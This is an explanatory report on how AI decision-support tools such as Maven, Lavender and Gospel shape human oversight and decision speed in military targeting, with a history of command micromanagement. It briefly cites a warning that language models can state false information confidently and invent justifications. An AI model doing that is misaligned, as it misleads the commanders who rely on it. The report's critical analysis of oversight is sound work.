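# How AI decision-support changes human oversight and decision speed in military command

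## What are AI decision-support systems, and what counts as oversight?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to search intelligence reports, pick out possible targets in drone footage, compare plans and suggest which weapon to use against which target. The person has formal authority over the decision, but whether they also have real control over the result depends on their time, training and rank, and on what the screen shows.

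*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when programmers built it from intricate decision trees. A rule-based program, such as a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always returns the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn from examples. Developers give the program pictures that people have labelled "missile", the program fits a statistical model to them, and it then labels a new object a missile if it resembles the earlier examples closely enough. Developers therefore don't have to describe what a missile looks like from every angle. However, users often cannot tell why the program gave a particular answer or predict where it will fail.

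The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, not all of them for decision support, KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials about ten of the projects, including tools that identify targets and tools meant to improve tactical decisions.

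### Advisers and weapons

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel argues that decision-support systems do not make decisions, and that even a person who does exactly what the software proposes has still decided. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the same term but point out that the word "support" presumes that the software helps, when in many cases it appears to diminish the human role.

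At least on paper, a decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon because a person selects the target, even if the system proposes it. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) quotes the American definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on.

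In practice, the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is blurred, because the same target-recognition program can advise an officer or steer a munition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack. This requirement makes the Altius more like an armed decision-support system than an autonomous weapon, but it is a choice of design and procedure that the drone's owners could reverse.

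The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover systems that are not weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. On a plain reading, this excludes software that only recommends targets, even when a strike depends heavily on the recommendation. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The Just Security article urges the drafters to address AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, because it is unclear where they fit in the current categories.

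### One target, step by step

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, has five steps: finding a possible target (such as a vehicle standing beside a farm track), identifying it, approving a strike, striking, and assessing the result.

A radar detects an object it cannot classify. Fusion software matches the radar return with a drone's camera feed from the same place and minute, and shows both as one object on a map. By this point, people have already chosen where to send the drone and which feeds to connect.

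An image-recognition program then compares the shape with its training pictures, draws a box around it and attaches a label such as "armoured vehicle, 85 per cent". An analyst looks at the picture and accepts or corrects the label. The percentage measures how well the shape fits the program's model of armoured vehicles and does not indicate who is inside or what they are doing.

The vehicle is then added to a list of possible targets. Software can analyse what each target does, where it has been and what it connects to, and rank it against the others. A staff officer has to judge whether the ranking fits the mission, because a tank may rank highly but matter little to the current operation.

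The next step is matching weapons to targets, a mathematical problem with a standard form. The program takes a value for each target and the probability that each available weapon would destroy it, then searches for the assignment that minimizes the total expected value of the surviving targets. If a target has a value of 10 and the chosen weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it, the expected value left is 3. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on target values that somebody has to assign. Another program may estimate the harm to nearby civilians, though older tools of this type can miss passing people or cars.

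A commander then approves or refuses the attack, often with a lawyer's advice. At this stage, someone must judge whether the vehicle is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC holds that no technical indicator can replace that judgement. If the commander approves, a crew fires while others watch for changes that should stop the attack, such as a family walking up the track. Software can then help compare images from before and after the attack, and analysts advise whether to strike again.

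The whole sequence may take weeks or months for a planned target and far less for one that appears without warning, while air defence crews have only seconds.

Errors pass from one program in the chain to the next. If four linked programs are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four are right only about 81 per cent of the time. Human checks between the steps exist partly to catch these errors. Holland Michel worries that newer systems combine several steps into one output, which removes those checks and leaves the last person in the chain able only to approve or reject a finished plan, based on whether they trust the machine.

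Officers often explain the appeal of these systems with a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd described fighting as a loop in which each side observes (gathers information), orients (interprets it using what it already knows), decides, acts, and then observes what has changed. A side that completes the loop faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that no longer exists. Decision-support software mostly helps with observing and orienting, by sifting and assembling data, but it can also rank options for the decision. Armed forces adopt it largely in the hope of a faster loop, though critics dispute whether Boyd's model is a good guide to what they should automate.

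### The main kinds of system

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the software by its output: a description of what is there, a prediction of what is likely, or a prescription of what to do. Many products do all three, so they are easier to understand when grouped by task.

Image recognition is the most familiar kind of AI decision support. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. By 2019, the footage from the Middle East came to over 4 million hours. Within its first year, the project was supporting operations against the Islamic State. Its current interface, the Maven Smart System, combines drone video with satellite images, infrared and location data, and marks potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones. US forces used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria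 in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of the US command for the region, said at the time that people had double-checked the recommendations.

Other systems score people. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly collected records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and looked for patterns of travel and contact typical of couriers for terrorist groups. It gave everyone in the data a score. Such scores informed drone strikes, though probably as one input among several.

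Some decision-support software proposes or ranks targets. The best-known system in use is the Gospel, which the Israeli military has used to draw up lists of buildings to strike in Gaza. Ukraine's Kropyva is used after a target has been found. A scout enters the coordinates of a Russian position on a tablet, and the application sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the ballistic calculations. Reportedly, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. It is uncertain whether Kropyva contains any AI, and some experts call Ukrainian software of this type traditional.

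Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise reports, write briefings and answer questions about a body of intelligence, though Wood and colleagues describe the briefings and reports as advertised uses. Ukrainian forces combine satellite, drone and sensor data using MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that includes a language component. Palantir says users can question it in plain English, but Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

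The differences matter for oversight because some outputs are easier to check than others. An analyst can look at a drone image and see that what the system labelled a tank is a tractor, but no one can tell at a glance from a man's phone records that he is not a courier.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Debate about human control usually starts with the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. One example is a guided missile that flies itself to a tank the firing crew has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone needing to intervene. The Pentagon classifies the last two as autonomous.

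American policy requires weapon designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

Decision-support systems are designed with a human in the loop, but this does not by itself make them safe, because the phrase describes only the person's position. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude from research on autonomous weapons that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. Assessing oversight therefore requires asking what the person can actually do from that position.

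### Four conditions for real oversight

Here, human oversight means a person's real ability to understand, question, change or stop a decision that a machine has shaped. The ICRC's recommendations and others' work on training give four conditions for it.

The person reviewing a recommendation needs the evidence behind it, some idea of its uncertainty, and ideally a second source to check it against. It also helps to know how often the system has been wrong lately, which requires someone to track its errors. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects in use.

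Oversight also requires time. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to find a mistake will not find it in one minute, however good the evidence on the screen.

Competence means understanding the target, the law and the AI system. The system tends to fail in settings unlike those in its training data, so its user has to know which settings the data covered and notice when the conditions of the war no longer match them. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators who take part in lethal operations.

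Finally, the person needs authority to refuse. The ICRC speaks of keeping the operational capacity to disregard a system's outputs. An officer who can reject a recommendation in theory, but must justify every rejection to an impatient superior and never has to justify an approval, has only part of that capacity.

In the earlier example of the vehicle by the farm track, a captain on the night shift sees a label, a figure of 85 per cent, a recommended artillery battery, and buttons to approve or reject the strike. She cannot open the drone footage, and the recommendation lapses in 30 seconds. Her training covered an earlier version of the software, and nobody has told her that its developers used pictures from a desert, while she is fighting over farmland. If she approves the strike, the log will record that a human approved it. She has the authority to reject it without asking anybody, but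 lacks the information, time and competence to use that authority well.

### Who in the chain decides

Command doctrine determines how much the captain's superiors leave her to decide. Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it. A brigade commander might order a battalion to keep the enemy off a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross, and leave the positions, timing and choice of targets to the battalion. Under centralised command, headquarters decides those details and expects subordinates to carry them out as written.

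Mission command comes from the Prussian and German armies of the nineteenth century, and the American and British armies wrote versions of it into their doctrine in the 1980s. They did so partly because the officer on the spot sees things that headquarters does not, and waiting for permission wastes time. Radios also fail or are jammed by the enemy, and a unit that knows the purpose of its orders can carry on without contact. Finally, a senior commander who directs every platoon has little attention left for the campaign. Mission command requires competent subordinates, trust in both directions, and superiors who tolerate some honest mistakes.

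Centralised command is useful even in armies that officially prefer decentralised command. Headquarters has to ration scarce aircraft and long-range missiles among competing units. Governments let only their most senior leaders authorise the release of nuclear weapons, and commanders often require senior approval for strikes that may kill many civilians. In micromanagement, by contrast, a senior commander directs details that doctrine leaves to subordinates. Until the twentieth century, distance prevented most micromanagement because generals could not see distant platoons well enough to direct them.

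## How much faster do military decisions become?

Armed forces adopt decision-support systems largely for speed, and their officials report very large gains. Some of the gains are probably real, but the public evidence for them is poor. Most of the figures come from the forces that use the software, others from people who spoke anonymously to journalists, and hardly any from independent measurement.

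The figures also measure different things. A headquarters may process more targets a day, the same number with fewer people, or each target in less time, and a gain of one kind doesn't imply the others. A record number of strikes doesn't prove that anybody decided faster, because a headquarters can also finish more targets by working on more at once. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the number of targets finished per day equals the number in process divided by the days each one takes. With 200 targets in process and half a day for each, a headquarters finishes 400 a day. If it hires enough staff to keep 400 in process, it finishes 800 a day, although each target still takes half a day.

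### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for the Maven Smart System comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. The corps helped develop the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole targeting cycle, first in simulations and later with live ammunition against practice targets. Company engineers sat beside them, and the developers revised the system every 90 days.

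In the CSET report *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) writes that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff.

The hundredfold gain is a saving in staff, from 2,000 people to 20. Later writers have described it as a saving in time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting "by a factor of 100". Her comparison doesn't support this. If the corps only matched the 2003 cell's performance, and performance includes speed, it was about as fast as its predecessor.

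Even the staff figure is imprecise. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the project, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, accuracy or both. She also compares the people inside one cell with everyone who supported the other, and the count of 20 may exclude the company engineers. Satellites and networks improved a great deal in the 20 years between the two cells, so AI accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Participants in an exercise reported the figure to a researcher, and nobody has published an independent measurement to support it.

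Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike. That would allow 3.6 seconds per decision for one person working alone, or 72 seconds if 20 people shared the work. Probasco describes this as a goal, and the corps has not reported reaching it.

The software saves effort in gathering data and moving it between systems, though it is harder to see how much. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, says that before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the feeds on a single map, and by 2024 Central Command,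 the US headquarters for the Middle East, was using it to draw on 179 data sources. A user can select a target the software has detected, compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

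These tools remove clerical work around judging whether a target is lawful, but they don't make anyone better or faster at the judgement itself. This benefit can disappear when the algorithms perform badly. During the exercises, soldiers noticed that shifting weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off for this reason.

CSIS also cites a figure for speed from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told her that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and that language models add a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now 50 times as fast. But the claim, as CSIS quotes it, doesn't include the original targeting time or define the task, so an outsider can't test it.

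### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, reportedly including a girls' school in Minab. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Stanley later said they had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days and that Maven had helped (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All three counts come from the American military.

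These figures give an average of 342 targets a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which would raise the average to about 430. Both averages are consistent with a CSIS estimate, quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

The pace was highest on the first day and, going by Stanley's dates, fell to about 290 a day after 11 March. American forces presumably had the same software throughout, so something else must have determined the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets left. President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target". By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, according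 to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. In September, Stanley asked whether American supply chains could support such a campaign for months or years.

Preparation also contributed to the first day's total. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which two unnamed people said that Maven had proposed hundreds of targets while planners were still preparing for a possible attack. It supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Staff could therefore have reviewed many of them days or weeks before the first strike, so a thousand strikes in one day need not have required a thousand decisions that day.

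CSIS calls the 1,000 strikes "a tenfold increase" over what was possible before Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's description of the campaign's opening as nearly double the scale of the American assault on Iraq in 2003 (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). A force that managed about half as much in 2003 could presumably have managed more than a tenth as much just before Maven. However, "scale" might mean something other than targets, and CSIS may have a different earlier campaign in mind. The tenfold figure would make more sense as output per analyst.

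The official claim about time saved comes from Cooper, who said in a video of 11 March that advanced AI tools could cut some processes from "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds. He did not name the tools or the processes. Two months later, Kahn and colleagues wrote that information was reaching senior commanders in minutes. One of the Washington Post's unnamed sources went further, saying that commanders had moved from weeks of preparation to decisions in nearly real time.

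Only some steps in planning a campaign could shrink that much. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the staff work involved. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places nobody may strike, such as schools. Specialists match weapons to the targets and a lawyer advises. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for each unit. Software can search a database or match weapons in seconds, but a lawyer still needs time to advise. Cooper added that humans would always make the final decisions, so by "seconds" he presumably meant the searching and sorting beforehand.

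Two other officials have given specific figures. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said AI gets intelligence about threats into cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. His figures, reported in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, amount to a gain of at least 400-fold. An official at Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, said a summary of the previous day's movements now takes about 15 seconds, a task that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no independent check of that saving. Neither claim involves a decision to attack, and both are plausible because they concern passing on or condensing existing information.

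It is unclear how much of the gain comes from Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic that runs inside Maven. Manson's unnamed sources called it central to the operations against Iran. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. The parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model, which favours Defense One's view. The Washington Post's sources credited Maven and Claude jointly for the list of hundreds of targets, so their account doesn't show what Claude contributed.

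Maven is popular in the armed forces. A Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. That growth suggests that users find the software helpful, but it doesn't show how quickly they make decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Manson that AI initially screened data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, but he didn't say how long they spent on each target. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

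### Gaza and the 20-second review

In Gaza, the argument has been about review time. Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommended buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, claimed that its AI targeting system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas officers had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, uses illustrative figures to make a similar comparison, with a human process finding 100 targets a year and an AI system finding 50 a day. Both comparisons cover how many targets a system can propose and leave out the time a person took to approve each one.

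In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

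The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

Later reporting has also cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues judge it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote because the dispute is outside their paper's subject, and they don't offer another estimate of the review time.

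The two accounts can also both be true. A commander can set the score at which names go to officers, which would explain why so many reached them, and the officers can then make a habit of approving each name in 20 seconds. Logs of when each officer opened and closed each file would settle the matter. Without them, the 20-second figure rests on anonymous officers' testimony about one period of the war, which deserves some weight but can't be treated as an average for the whole campaign.

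There is less evidence for Ukraine. Delta, the Ukrainian military's main battlefield system, puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map. Kahn and colleagues list it with two artillery programs, GIS Arta and Kropyva, as software that combines sensor data and recommends actions, but they give no decision times for any of the three. Like Maven, Delta probably saves time by sparing people the work of collecting reports and passing them on. A useful figure for Delta would have to state when timing starts and stops, because the time from sighting to order leaves out the minutes a gun crew needs to aim and fire.

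### Ten minutes out of sixty

Suppose a targeting cycle takes 60 minutes. A person spends ten of them judging whether to strike, and the other 50 go to finding the target, moving data and choosing a weapon. If AI cuts those 50 minutes to five, the cycle takes 15 minutes and is four times as fast. The person still spends ten minutes on the judgment, but that is now two thirds of the cycle instead of one sixth.

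| Minutes for all other steps | Minutes of human judgement | Whole cycle | Human share | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 17% | none |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 67% | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 95% | 5.7 times |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6 times |

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the time taken by the rest unchanged, which limits how fast the whole can become. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Here, even instant software can't make the cycle more than six times as fast.

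Once software has cut the 50 minutes of searching and matching to five, a commander who wants to save more time will look to the ten minutes of human judgement. Halving the search and matching time would save only two and a half minutes, while halving the judgement time would save five. If the target will drive away in eight minutes, even software that took no time would leave the commander two minutes late, and only a shorter review could make up the difference.

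Cukor's estimate is more extreme. If analysis takes three minutes in every 100 and software gathers data ten times as fast, analysis grows to about a quarter of the total time, and if software gathers data a hundred times as fast, it grows to about three quarters.

The example assumes that the steps happen one after another and that judgement always takes ten minutes. In practice, a lawyer can start reading while the software is still matching weapons, and a clearer display may help a reviewer reach the same conclusion sooner. The software can also add work. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, points out that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

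The same article's figure of roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision in Iran comes from dividing a day by 1,000 strikes. This assumes that one person makes the decisions one after another and prepares none of them in advance. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes per decision. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators' time to review a target is "exceedingly small". He may well be right, but review time can't be calculated from the number of strikes alone.

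Reviewing 342 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 57 hours, which seven or eight people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Even if reviewers rejected four candidates for every one they approved, fewer than 40 people could do the work. A large armed force can provide that many reviewers, but adding reviewers doesn't help when a single target is about to move or when only one senior officer may approve strikes. A commander who personally approved all 342 strikes would have about four minutes for each, without sleep, and would soon have to delegate the approvals or skim them.

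## Did earlier networks make commanders micromanage?

Commanders who can't approve every strike have to choose which decisions to keep. Soldiers have long complained that better communications lead commanders to keep too many, because senior officers interfere more when they can see more. Armies had telegraphs, radios, helicopters and drone video well before software began recommending targets, so the complaint can be tested on cases without AI. Many officers testify that such interference happened, but it is harder to establish how often it did and whether the equipment caused it.

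### From the telegraph to the helicopter

During the Crimean War of 1853–56, generals in England began telegraphing daily plans to the front. P. W. Singer (2009) gives this as an early example of interference from a distance in *Tactical Generals*. Radio later extended commanders' reach to smaller units. Hitler used it to send detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front, bypassing his army's staff.

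By the 1960s the White House could telephone an infantry battalion commander in the Vietnamese bush. His brigade, division and corps commanders might also be circling above him in helicopters, offering advice or giving orders, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016). During the 1975 attempt to rescue the American cargo ship Mayaguez, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he eventually turned his radios off.

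Writers on micromanagement look for cases of interference, so these stories can't show how common it was. George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, also had radio and teletype, but Singer credits him with setting broad goals and keeping plans simple enough for a lieutenant to carry out. Hitler distrusted his generals and might well have interfered even if he had only had couriers. McGrath, who wrote a history of battle command from Alexander the Great to Iraq for the US Army, attributes success to the interplay of technology and the commander's personal technique. That seems roughly right for Marshall and Hitler, who used similar equipment very differently.

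### The price of more information

In *Command in War* (1985), which covers two thousand years, the military historian Martin van Creveld explained why headquarters keep asking for more information. According to the bookseller Powell's, the book finds that inventions such as the telegraph, radio and helicopter gave commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities.

Van Creveld sees command as an attempt to cope with uncertainty. A headquarters can either gather more information or reduce the amount it needs by giving units their own resources and letting them decide. The second approach moves uncertainty up the hierarchy. The general knows less about what each company is doing, but the company no longer has to wait for him to decide.

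Gathering more information creates work, much of it for the people who supply the information, even when it looks like the safer choice. A company commander stops what he is doing to write a report, his battalion summarises it, and the brigade summarises the summary. Each level takes time and loses or distorts something. If headquarters rewards speed, it gets fast reports, many of them wrong. In addition to these reports, Van Creveld wanted commanders to have a "directed telescope", an independent way to find out a particular thing, such as sending a trusted officer to look.

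In *Tyranny of the Immediate*, a Canadian staff-college paper, McMullen (2020) applies this argument to digital command systems. He cites the British theorist Jim Storr's rule that information grows with the square of the number of people involved, while their capacity to process it grows only in proportion to their number. British and American tactical headquarters in the 2003 Iraq war had staffs over 25 per cent larger than in the 1991 Gulf War. By Storr's rule, 25 per cent more people generate about 56 per cent more information, which leaves each person with 25 per cent more to handle. The rule is rough, but Fordham (2022), in a thesis on British headquarters in the same two wars, also argues that their growth strained command and slowed the flow of information to subordinates.

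A commander with a good network may also put off deciding because the next report could settle the matter. McMullen notes that the historians John Ferris and Michael Handel called this the "Schwarzkopf syndrome", after the American commander in the Gulf War.

The fullest testimony comes from *Nanomanagement* (Sowers, 2011), a doctoral thesis by an American officer who had served in Iraq. He interviewed 52 mid-level officers, 31 British and 21 American, about their tours in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. Forty-seven said that demands for information had grown. One American had sent his superiors a single page a day on his first tour. On his second, the outline for an operation began at six pages and grew to 22. Another said that, a minute after one of his soldiers was shot, superiors wanted to know which shoulder the bullet had hit.

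Computers only partly explain this. The war also changed from an invasion, when moving units could report only the most urgent news, to an occupation run partly from offices. Demanding reports is also different from interfering, since a general who insists on 22 pages may still leave the plan alone.

### The tactical general and the strategic corporal

Singer uses the term "tactical generals" for generals who take over decisions that captains and colonels normally make in individual fights.

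His best-known case is a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone. The general saw two insurgent leaders enter a compound, followed by other men openly carrying weapons. He concluded that the compound was a lawful target and that any civilians inside must know what it was being used for. He ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb himself. In the second case, a special operations captain in Iraq was hunting an insurgent who had escaped a raid. A one-star general four levels above him, watching by drone from Baghdad, told him by radio where to put his unit and individual soldiers.

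Singer treats the two generals as examples of one problem, but the one-star general is a much clearer case of micromanagement. He was doing the captain's job while the captain was there to do it. The four-star general was deciding on the kind of strike that often needs senior approval anyway, and he had two hours to think. Singer's objection to the four-star general is that when a general does the work of captains and majors, such as picking a bomb, they can't take over the strategic questions he has set aside. Singer also reports a former drone squadron commander's worry that lieutenants who learn to defer to the people at the screens will become colonels with no experience of making decisions.

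Charles Krulak, a US Marine Corps general, had described the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices can affect the whole war because technology has put far more destructive power in his hands. In Singer's example, a 20-year-old corporal can call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel would once have directed. Singer calls the tactical general the inverse of this figure, but the corporal may also help to produce the general, because superiors have a strong reason to watch a corporal whose mistake can cause a political crisis.

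Much of Singer's evidence comes from anonymous interviews. In a shorter essay, *Robots and the Rise of "Tactical Generals"*, Singer (2009) said that people in the service feared that discussing the subject would harm their careers. Some of his witnesses did speak openly, including Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded American ground forces in Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle in Afghanistan that Predator drones broadcast to offices around the world. He said that staff at higher headquarters rang his own staff during the fighting to ask for information and make suggestions, which he called "disruptive". This is enough to establish that the practice existed. Singer says examples "run rampant", but he doesn't say how many operations he looked at or in how many of them the generals didn't intervene.

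### How watching turns into ordering

In the summer of 2006, Sowers watched a general direct a squad from a Baghdad command post, and he reconstructed the episode from his notes. A drone showed two men beside a van, putting a heavy object into a freshly dug hole. The general was sure it was a roadside bomb, but his lawyer couldn't confirm hostile intent, so the general couldn't fire. He sent in a squad that was two minutes away and asked for a direct line to it. The men fled to a compound. When the soldiers headed for the wrong building, the general redirected them to the right one, and they came out with two prisoners.

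The video made this possible, because without it the general would have heard about the van in a report, if at all. The direct line then made it easy to intervene, because a general can give a squad an order in seconds and few sergeants will argue. An order sent down through division, brigade, battalion and company takes longer, and each headquarters on the way can question or adapt it.

The risk of blame gives a general a reason to use the line. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Nanomanagement a Challenge to Those Combating Terrorism*, Sowers cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that administrators find ways to make a decision themselves if a subordinate's mistake will get them into trouble. Singer's four-star general wanted to see to the strike personally because he would have to answer for dead civilians. The harm done by interfering, such as a captain's lost time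 or confidence, seldom gets a general into trouble.

Sowers also suspects a simpler motive: "they can, so they do". Senior officers spend much of their time on budgets and slide presentations, and the screen lets them return to the work they joined the army to do.

Finally, seeing the picture makes people think they know enough to give orders. During Anaconda, commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan placed Americans there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks looked at a digital map that showed no Iraqi units near several of his own. He concluded that those units were idle and reportedly berated the commander of his land forces. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups of irregulars too small to appear on the map.

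In Baghdad the picture was accurate and the general's directions helped. But another screen in the same room showed how many bodies were found on the city's streets each morning, which indicated that Iraq was sliding into civil war. That problem needed a general's attention because no squad leader could deal with it.

### What the officers in Iraq reported

About three-quarters of the officers Sowers interviewed said that someone above their immediate superior had contacted and directed them.

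The type of equipment made a large difference. American vehicles carried trackers that showed their positions on a shared digital map, and officers mostly liked them because they no longer had to radio their locations repeatedly and could see their neighbours. Only one officer described a superior using a tracker to control him. His men had started to leave a checkpoint to help a convoy under attack, and within a minute a headquarters three levels up asked why they were moving and ordered them back. McMullen retells the incident as evidence that trackers encourage micromanagement, without mentioning that it was the only such case Sowers found.

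Drone video caused far more resentment than the trackers, especially among officers whose superiors could see the pictures when they couldn't. These officers called it "Kill TV". One said that a mission started two and a half hours late because a commander two levels up wanted to watch and the drone couldn't find his men, who were in the right place. The trackers also let superiors see units but didn't cause similar trouble, which suggests that visibility alone doesn't produce interference. Perhaps an icon on a map gives a general much less to comment on than video of a raid.

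Commanders also seem to have interfered less as they gained experience. An American officer recalled that on his first tour, in 2003 and 2004, everyone from the brigade commander down watched a few soldiers and added "their two cents". When he returned in 2007, his company had the video, and the battalion and brigade watched but didn't intervene. He said that by then everyone had heard the horror stories, and no general wanted to be in one.

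A British officer had the opposite experience. On his 2007 tour, his brigade headquarters watched a supply convoy under attack 200 kilometres away and sent it minute-by-minute suggestions. He thought a very similar incident had probably happened on his 2004 tour, but he had heard about it only some two days after the people on the spot had dealt with it. Subordinates sometimes told him afterwards that such suggestions hadn't helped. He still thought headquarters had been right to intervene on other occasions, when it could see enemy firing positions that the commander on the ground could not.

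These recollections are the closest Sowers comes to comparing command before and after a system arrived. He had planned a survey, but officers changed jobs within and between tours, and most would answer the questions for only one job. He therefore counted how many officers remembered being bypassed, not how often it happened. His sample may understate the problem, because it consisted of career officers on staff courses and left out those who had quit, some over lack of autonomy. But his pilot interviews ended by asking for incidents of severe monitoring, which tends to draw out extreme cases.

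Singer and McMullen don't provide a before-and-after count either. A useful count would record every order that skipped a level of command, in similar units with and without video, during the same phase of a war. The claim that live video increases interference is plausible and well attested, but the size of the increase will remain unknown until someone has those figures.

### When a senior commander should step in

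Some intervention by senior commanders is justified. Nobody knows a general's intentions better than the general, as Singer concedes, and battles have been lost because subordinates misread those intentions. When a single strike could bring down a government or widen a war, a senior officer who will answer for the result has a fair claim to make the decision.

Politics may explain more of the centralisation than networks do. An article in Wavell Room, a British military journal, attributes it to legal scrutiny, fear of bad publicity and a low tolerance for casualties. It says that only ministers and officers of two-star rank and above have real authority to make decisions in the British Army. If these political pressures are the cause, taking away the video would not make generals more willing to delegate.

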